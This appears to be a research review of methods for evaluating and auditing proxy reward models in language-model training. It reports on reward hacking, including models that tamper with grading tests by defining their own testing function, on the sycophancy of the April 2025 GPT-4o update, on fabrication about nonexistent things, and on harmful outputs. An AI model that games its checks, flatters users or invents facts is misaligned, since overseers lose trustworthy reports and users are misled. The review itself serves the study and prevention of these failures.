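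Across the judges Lai and colleagues used for training, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the average performance of the resulting policy was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark. For the fidelity score, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures come from only seven judges, two of which they had trained to pass a similar check.

Much of the contrast also depends on RRM-32B. When the correlations are recalculated from the published scores of the other six judges, they range from 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and from 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. The check of reasons therefore did better mostly because it gave a low score to RRM-32B, the only judge that led to a collapse. Developers would most want to predict this kind of failure, but a single collapse is weak evidence that the check would predict others.

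Training a judge only to choose correctly can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when the choice and the reason were both right raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered that share to 29.2%.

A developer with few human labels could ask people to write a short reason for each choice. A language model could then compare each reason with those given by every candidate judge, so one human reason could test them all. The method can't be used on reward models that output only a number, and it may reject a sound explanation that differs from the human one. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what actually determines its choices, so it could pass the check and still reward answers for using bullet points.

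### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A proxy can rank answers perfectly and still be a poor teacher if it barely separates the answers that the policy usually writes. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, which underlies PPO and similar methods, each step changes an answer's score inside the policy by an amount proportional to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

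Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. Proxy A gives the better one 0.01 and the worse one −0.01, and it gives −1 to nonsense that the policy never writes. Proxy B gives the two answers 0.5 and −0.5. Both proxies rank the answers correctly, but the push towards the better answer is 50 times larger under B (0.25) than under A (0.005). A's scores can't be scaled up if they must stay between −1 and 1, because nonsense already scores −1.

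Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is the variance of a proxy's scores over the answers the policy writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate proxy is always best, because only the order of the scores matters. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found accuracy more useful for predicting best-of-n.

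In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of six proxies. Another reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold reward in place of human judgments. Five of the proxies were trained on ArmoRM's preference labels. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed into a narrower range but kept in the same order, which made it perfectly accurate by this standard. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies.

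The table shows how well each measure predicted the rise in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts:

| Measure | Correlation with the rise in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and both accuracies combined | 0.94 |

The negative figures don't mean that accuracy is harmful. There were only six proxies, and one was deliberately both accurate and slow. Accurate proxies typically reached a given gold reward with less change to the policy. With longer training, the gold reward stopped rising sooner under less accurate proxies and sometimes fell.

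Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise to match. A developer can measure reward variance without human labels by scoring a sample of the policy's answers. This can identify a proxy that would train the policy slowly, but high variance isn't evidence that a proxy would train it toward the right behavior.

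### Wrong rankings that do little damage

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some have little effect on training. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt have an average proxy score of 3. If the proxy scores the better of two answers 1 and the worse one 2, the ranking is wrong, but training generally makes both answers less likely because both score below average. If the proxy instead scores the worse answer 4, training makes that answer more likely.

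*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a measure called harm-aware accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as an error only if a rejected answer scores at least as high as the policy's average. "Harm" here means a smaller or slower rise in gold reward, so an error that could injure someone gets no extra weight.

Some proxy errors can speed up training. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time and bad answers the other 79%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the push is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the policy initially moves towards the mediocre answer and can get stuck there for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training slightly lowers that answer's probability and the policy moves towards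 the best answer instead.

The same effect can occur with partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. A rubric that adds up scores for separate criteria might cause the same problem.

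To test harm-aware accuracy, four small language models were trained with each of 13 reward models, three times per pairing, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to less regret. The improvement was modest, though. No version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the training result, and some correlations were negative.

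Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the dataset used to train the policy. This suggests that a developer with few human labels should use them on prompts from the planned training run, not on a general benchmark. Shang and colleagues think rankings alone may carry too little information for any adjusted version of accuracy to predict well.

They also tried giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes, but this didn't consistently help. In theory, errors on sufficiently unlikely answers have almost no effect, but the proof requires the answers' starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Ignoring unlikely answers would be risky for a developer worried about rare failures, because optimisation can make those answers common, as in the three-answer example.

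### Predictions from smaller training runs

A developer could also train small models first and use the results to predict a larger run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) do this for coding tasks with known loopholes that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem. They predict the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit a loophole.

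How often a model cheated before training predicted poorly when it would reach the onset. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it. Changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt could shift the onset substantially, and it also varied between runs with identical settings.

Their simulator works in four steps:

1. For each prompt, it estimates the chance that the untrained model's answer is correct, exploits a loophole or does neither.
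2. It draws a batch of imaginary answers using these chances.
3. It updates the chances for all prompts, using rules fitted to real training runs of a smaller model.
4. It repeats the process many times to get a range of possible onset times.

Deng and colleagues fitted the rules to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups that the simulator hadn't seen. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation with the real order of the set-ups was 0.85. Estimates based on five real runs of each set-up did worse, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Five runs give a noisy estimate because the onset varies widely, whereas the simulator combines evidence from many prompts and steps.

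Training prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6%. Of all the predictions in this section, the simulator's come closest to showing in advance when training will go wrong. But they cover different ways of training with the same reward, not different reward models. Each proxy would probably need its own small runs, because its flaws would differ. The method also needs an automatic detector for the cheating, so it can't predict the effects of a flaw that nobody has recognised.

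### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This well-documented failure involved expert judgment as well as the reactions of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

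Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

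The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it shared a source of error with that reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and product usage among the measures it uses in such tests. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained partly on their approval will score better on these measures as it becomes more flattering. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without removing the bias. The experts were fewer, but they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended rather than whether users liked it.

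This case shows that a model can pass large aggregate tests and still have a serious fault that a few careful people partly notice. It doesn't show how reliable testers' doubts are, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward signal, because the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

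## Audits aimed at high-scoring and high-stakes outputs

A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 300 labeled inputs. A developer with a few hundred labels can expect to find such faults only by targeting some of the labels. Two sensible targets are inputs on which a mistake would do far more harm than usual and outputs that the proxy scores very highly.

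### Reserving labels for high-stakes inputs

Suppose 1% of the inputs in a pool are high-stakes, such as questions about drug doses, and two new proxies have these error rates:

| | Ordinary inputs (99%) | High-stakes inputs (1%) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 5% | 2% | 4.97% |
| Proxy B | 3% | 30% | 3.27% |

B has the better average, so labelling a random sample favours it. A random sample of 300 inputs contains about three that are high-stakes, and 41% of the time it contains no high-stakes input that B gets wrong.

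If the developer reserves 50 labels for high-stakes inputs, B makes about 15 mistakes and A about one. In more than 99.8% of such samples, B makes at least six mistakes and A makes at most five. But the sample is too small to show that A is safe, since one mistake in 50 is consistent with a true error rate of 10%.

The developer must then weight the results. If the other 250 labels go to ordinary inputs, high-stakes inputs make up a sixth of the labels but only 1% of the pool. Counting mistakes without weighting would therefore give incorrect error rates of 4.5% for A and 7.5% for B. Survey statisticians weight stratified samples like this one by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the pool and adding the results. On average, this gives the error rates in the last column of the table.

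To compare harm instead of accuracy, the developer also multiplies by the cost of a mistake. If a high-stakes mistake does c times as much harm as an ordinary one, the expected harm per 1,000 inputs is

A: 49.5 + 0.2c

B: 29.7 + 3c

A is the better choice once c exceeds about 7. At c = 100, B does almost five times as much harm as A. The developer doesn't need a precise value of c, because anything well above 7 leads to the same choice.

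At c = 100, the 250–50 split measures the difference in harm as precisely as about 6,200 random labels would, if the two proxies never err on the same input. Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling, gives an even better split. It assigns labels to each group in proportion to the product of the group's share of the pool, the harm of a mistake there and the standard deviation of the difference between the proxies. Here it would assign about 190 of the 300 labels to the 1% of inputs that are high-stakes.

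### When nobody can recognise them in advance

If a developer has no way to pick out high-stakes inputs before labelling, finding 50 of them takes about 5,000 random labels. A rough filter, such as a keyword list or a language model that reads each prompt, can usually reduce that number.

Suppose a filter flags 2% of the pool and catches 80% of the high-stakes inputs. Only 40% of the flagged inputs are then high-stakes. The false alarms weaken the test, but it is still useful because B makes about seven mistakes on 50 labeled inputs from the flagged set, while A makes about two.

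Missed inputs are a worse problem. The filter misses a fifth of the high-stakes inputs, and there is a 60% chance that 250 random labels on the unflagged part of the pool would include none of them. If B's mistakes fall mainly on inputs the filter misses, perhaps because both rely on the same obvious words, the audit will wrongly clear B. Asking people to mark the stakes of every input they label, flagged or not, at least gives an estimate of how much the filter misses.

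### Why high-scoring outputs deserve labels

Optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that the proxy scores highly, so mistakes on those outputs count for more than their present frequency suggests. Under best-of-n, the share of selected outputs that come from the top 1% of proxy scores is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Best-of-n sampling selects an output from the top 1% of proxy scores 15% of the time at n = 16 and 63% of the time at n = 100. A random sample of 300 outputs would include only about three from that top 1%. A developer planning to use best-of-100 should therefore divide the outputs into bands by score, label some from each, and weight each band by its share of the selected outputs rather than its share of the pool.

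Each proxy has its own top scores, so labels aimed at one candidate's favourites are less informative about the others.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading top scores can be in a robotics task. The robot policy learned by imitating short recorded action sequences. Each starting state had an existing sequence and four alternatives. A video model generated a video of each sequence's imagined outcome, and a reward model scored the video. The gold reward was a utility between 0 and 1, calculated with a formula from the results of running the same actions in a simulator.

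In 384 test states, the reward model scored one of the alternatives highest 310 times. In 219 of those cases, the alternative was worse than the existing sequence. Replacing the existing sequences with the top-scoring alternatives still raised average utility slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the total gain from the 91 improvements exceeded the total loss from the other cases.

Kong and colleagues then trained a second model, the auditor, to predict where the reward model overestimates. They define an overestimate as a predicted utility of at least 0.58 with an actual utility of at most 0.42 and a gap of at least 0.20. The auditor computes its risk score from the reward model's predictions, their uncertainty and simple measures of the video's quality.

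Of the 310 top-scoring alternatives, 23 were overestimates by this definition. The auditor gave a randomly chosen overestimate a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other case 77% of the time. The fifth it ranked safest contained one overestimate. The fifth it ranked riskiest (62 cases) contained 14, or 61% of the total, so checking only those cases would have missed nine.

The full method accepts an alternative only if its predicted advantage is above 0.15 and its audit risk is at most 0.50. This cut the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 were still worse than the original, and left average utility unchanged. But policies trained on the selected sequences succeeded on 76.3% of trials, compared with 74.8% for the same rule without the auditor and 73.3% for the existing sequences. In a test with 60 sets of recordings from a real robot, the method raised the number of selected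 sequences that completed the task cleanly from 35 to 42.

The dataset for training and testing the reward model and auditor contained 32,000 pairs of imagined videos and simulator runs. A developer with a few hundred human labels can't train an auditor this way. A cheaper judge could supply the training labels, but the auditor would learn nothing about errors that the judge also makes.

### Auditing where a hack gains most

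A developer can also collect labels while the policy is training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this for tasks where a cheap check decides whether each answer passes. In their experiments, the cheap checks were tests that a model could tamper with. On programming problems from LeetCode, for example, a model could define its own testing function, which the grader then ran. A hack is an answer that passes the cheap check but fails a reliable one. The reliable check, which served as the gold reward, needed no human judgment. It was the problem's real test suite for LeetCode and an exact checker for Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game.

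The policy was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. In a group of 16 where every failure earns the same reward, a single passing answer has an advantage of 3.75. If four answers pass, each has an advantage of 1.68, and if eight pass, each has 0.97. Training therefore reinforces a hack most when few other answers to the same prompt pass.

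The audit budget is a fixed fraction of all passing answers in a batch. Li and colleagues audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the next group would exceed the budget. They audit that group with a probability chosen to use up the rest of the budget on average.

They also changed the reward for a caught hack. On LeetCode, a pass earns 3.5 and a well-formed failure 0.5. In a group with four hacks and twelve such failures, the average is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it. Giving the caught hacks the failure reward would make all 16 rewards equal, and the group would teach the policy nothing. Li and colleagues instead give them

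2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

The average becomes −0.25 and each hack scores 2.25 below it, so training now discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the order of auditing is the best possible. For groups with k passes, the value of one label is

value = (average push towards hacks without an audit − average push with one) / k

If this value is never negative and never rises with k, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first leaves the smallest expected push towards hacks. This is because spending the budget resembles packing a knapsack with divisible items, where the best plan is to take items in descending order of value per unit of weight. The condition holds in a simple case where each group's passes are either all hacks or all correct, and hacks are no more likely in groups with more passes. In that case, a label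 in a one-pass group is worth at least 2.2 times as much as one in a four-pass group.

The theorem covers only designs that audit whole groups, choose them by the number of passes, and give every caught hack the same reward. It also describes only a single update, so Li and colleagues tested experimentally whether the advantage lasts through training.

The LeetCode experiment started from a version of Qwen3-4B for which 24% of training answers were hacks, with a third of passing answers audited and 40 steps of training. Auditing the groups with the lowest pass rates first reduced hacking to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule but groups audited in random order, hacks made up 36% to 52% of answers in the last ten steps. Auditing single answers at random left the share of hacks at 46% to 56%, about the same as with no audit (53%). Auditing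 low-pass groups first also used about half as many labels as random auditing, because passing answers became rarer as hacking declined.

The share of labels that caught a hack differed much less. In the first five steps, it was 55% to 63% for low-pass labels and 44% to 46% under random group order. The large difference in outcome seems to come from where the caught hacks were and from how hacking compounds. If training reinforces hacks more than the audits suppress them, the next batch contains more hacks.

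Targeting the audits was not enough without the harsher, reversing penalty. When caught hacks received only the ordinary failure reward, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left hacking at 46%, compared with 42% for eight random groups. With the reversing penalty, auditing the eight lowest groups left it at 0.04%. Checking 20% of passing answers suppressed hacking in both runs, but checking only 10% left it at 40% and 45%.

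In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared their low-pass audits with unbiased corrections, which apply importance weighting to the audits. At a 28% audit rate, one such correction turns a penalty of −0.8 into −5.94. Unbiased corrections also reduced hacking, but the resulting models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with low-pass audits. These corrections aim to match the result of auditing every passing answer, and that full audit came within about two points of the low-pass method, which used 28% as many labels. The loss in accuracy therefore came from noise in the correction and from how the audits were spread.

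All of this comes from two environments with a reliable checker, models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and short runs that began after hacking had appeared.

### Random audits and fines

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found much less benefit from aiming audits. They trained a small language model to answer general requests, using a proxy reward model of similar size. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models. Two Gemma 4 models then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before training. No people took part in either step.

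The paper borrows the term "rent" from economics for the amount by which an answer's proxy score exceeds its gold score, both in standard deviations. An unaudited answer earns its proxy score. An audited one earns

gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine. Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. Its rent is 1.5, which is 0.5 above the tolerance. If the developer audits 20% of answers with F = 5, a caught answer earns −2. If the developer audits 2% with F = 50, it earns −24.5. The expected fine is the same in both cases.

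| Audit | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones, by about four points for each tenfold increase in frequency (interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise. The most extreme advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits and −7.5 with 20% audits, so a few heavily fined answers dominated the updates when audits were rare. Frequent audits also put more gold scores into training, so the researchers tested that effect separately with 5% audits that replaced the proxy score with the gold score but imposed no fine. These reached only 68.0%, so the fines seem to matter more.

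The targeted rule selected an answer for audit whenever the main proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy built on a different base model did. Random auditing at 5% raised the win rate by 0.28 points per thousand audits, and targeted auditing raised it by 0.26.

That comparison may be slightly unfair to targeting. The threshold was meant to select 5% of answers, but it selected 8.2% because the proxies diverged during training. The small gain from 5% to 20% suggests that extra audits bring diminishing returns, so a rule that makes more audits will tend to look worse per audit. Without adjusting for the number of audits, targeted audits gave a win rate about two points higher than 5% random audits, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3.

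A policy could also learn to stay just below the threshold for targeted audits. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method economists use to find taxpayers who report incomes just under a tax limit. With targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve predicts, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, which have no threshold. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this evidence is only preliminary.

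### Why aiming mattered more in one study

The two studies had different targets. Counting passes shows how strongly training would reinforce a hack if it went unnoticed. Disagreement between two proxies doesn't show how much an answer will influence training, or reveal errors that both proxies make.

The faults also behaved differently. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a hack either passes the test or doesn't, and hacking tended either to die out or to take over. Near that tipping point, slightly better targeting can decide the outcome. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, rent varied by degrees and gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, so better targeting could only help gradually. Their gold reward was also a model's score, which makes small gains harder to measure. Since nobody has run both targeting rules in one setting, we can't tell which of these differences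 matters most.

The two studies agree about the severity of penalties. With a 10% budget, Li and colleagues tried a penalty of −11.5 instead of −2.5. Hacking fell to 2%, then rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% soon after training resumed. Their noisy unbiased corrections, which also put large penalties on few answers, reduced accuracy.

Both designs would need a lot of human labelling. A full run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* generates 307,200 answers, so auditing 5% takes about 15,400 gold judgments. Both also change the reward during training instead of choosing between proxies. For a developer choosing a proxy, the low-pass result suggests using labels to look for the errors that optimisation would amplify most, not just the most likely ones.

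### Tests that need few new labels

Some faults show up when a developer edits examples that are already labeled. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of edit to pairs of answers from RM-Bench, a benchmark with known preferences. The edits should not change which answer is better. Five changed the prompt, for instance by adding typos, odd spacing or an irrelevant web link. The other five changed the answers by swapping in synonyms, lengthening them, adding structured formatting, translating them, or both translating and restructuring them.

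For each pair, the test uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the better answer and records how much the edit lowers it. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. If confidence falls by 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.2. Over 100 pairs, chance alone would produce a drop that large about 2% of the time. At the usual 5% level, a sound reward model would fail at least one of ten independent tests 40% of the time, so Zang and colleagues adjust the thresholds for the number of tests.

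The paper reports that 21 of 26 reward models fail on general conversation. Its results table shows 22 losing a significant amount of confidence under at least one edit, and 15 of these do so for both prompt edits and answer edits. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, synonyms in 20, and odd spacing in only three. Some of the drops may be reasonable, since swapping words or translating can make a good answer worse.

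Zang and colleagues also trained policies with five reward models that did well on the test and five that did badly. They trained each policy once on clean data and once on edited data, and GPT-5 compared the two versions. The worse a reward model had done on the test, the more the edited data harmed its policy (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two ends of the scale tends to strengthen such a correlation. The results also don't show which reward model produces the best policy, because GPT-5 compared each policy only with its own clean version.

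A perturbation test misses any error that the edit doesn't disturb. A reward model passes if it prefers the wrong answer both before and after the edit, or if it assigns a 50% preference probability to every pair. The test can reject a fragile proxy, but passing it is weak evidence that a proxy is right.

A developer can also write inputs for which the right behaviour is known in advance. Wang and colleagues compared policies trained on two proxies with the same accuracy, 79.8%, by asking the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. An honest model should answer that it can't verify them. A Gemma 4 model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels from this probe and a similar one found one borderline error.

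| | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83% and 95% | 10% and 21% |
| Trained on the first proxy | 97% and 100% | 10% and 10% |
| Trained on the second proxy | 17% and 30% | 67% and 98% |

The two figures in each cell are for policies built on two different base models. Accuracy was equal despite two opposite faults, either of which could be serious in a medical or legal setting.

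Scoring the untrained policies' answers with each proxy only partly predicted how training would change fabrication. The first proxy scored invented details at least about half a standard deviation above honest uncertainty, and training on it increased fabrication. The second proxy showed a similar preference on one policy's answers and none on the other's, but training on it reduced fabrication in both. The policies had probably learned to give advice on how to look the fact up, a third kind of answer that the comparison didn't cover.

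Developers can also run such stress tests on the answers a policy writes during training, to flag any whose score depends heavily on formatting and little on content. The flags are more useful when the fault is common. Suppose the test catches 80% of answers that exploit the proxy and wrongly flags 6% of the rest. If 20% of answers exploit the proxy, 77% of flagged answers are real cases. If one in 1,000 does, only 1.3% are, and a person has to read about 76 flagged answers to find one. Finding one by reading answers at random would still take about 13 times as much reading, but the test misses a fifth of the cases.

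### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

If a policy gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples contain no example 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get a usable estimate from 500 samples by importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the policy that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

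estimated rate = average of h × p/q

Here h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, p is the probability that the original policy writes exactly that answer, and q is the probability that the altered copy does. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. About 100 of 500 samples are then harmful, and each harmful one counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000.

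Angell and colleagues build the copy by adding a fixed vector to the policy's internal activations, which pushes it towards harmful answers. They avoid extreme weights by keeping the copy close to the original. To do this, they either mix the two models' predictions or use the copy to generate only the first few words and the original to finish the answer. They choose the settings they expect to give the least noise.

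Across five open models and 313 harmful requests, the estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and generally matched its results. The brute-force samples also showed that testing one answer per request can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the first try. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% and Qwen to 64%. For one request, the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases raised Qwen's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%.

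A trained judge model labeled the answers to the 313 requests as harmful or harmless. People could label them instead, but each request takes 500 samples, so this would be practical for very few requests. The method also needs access to the policy's weights, and it can't count harmful answers that the judge fails to flag.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method for measuring even rarer failures, those that safety training has made rare. The method makes a failure common again by reversing the change that training made to the model's word probabilities, measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back. With up to about 1,000 labelled samples, it estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. In the paper's running example,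 a security flaw in code, a simple program could recognise each failure. Sampling the model directly 2,000 times typically found no failures, which shows only that the rate is probably below one in 670.

These methods measure a policy's failure rate, which is the same whichever proxy the developer is considering. To compare proxies directly with these methods, the developer would have to train a policy on each proxy and estimate each policy's failure rate.

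For best-of-n, the developer may be able to take a shortcut by testing the proxies on the many harmful answers the altered copy has already produced. Suppose the untrained policy writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-100 will select that answer about 1% of the time if the proxy ranks it above everything else, and almost never if the proxy ranks it last. To see how each proxy ranks such answers, the developer could have people confirm that a few dozen of the copy's answers are harmful, then score them with every candidate alongside ordinary answers to the same prompts. Each label would test all the proxies at once, on the kind of output where a mistake does the most harm. None of these studies tried this, and the copy's harmful answers might differ from the ones the original policy would write.
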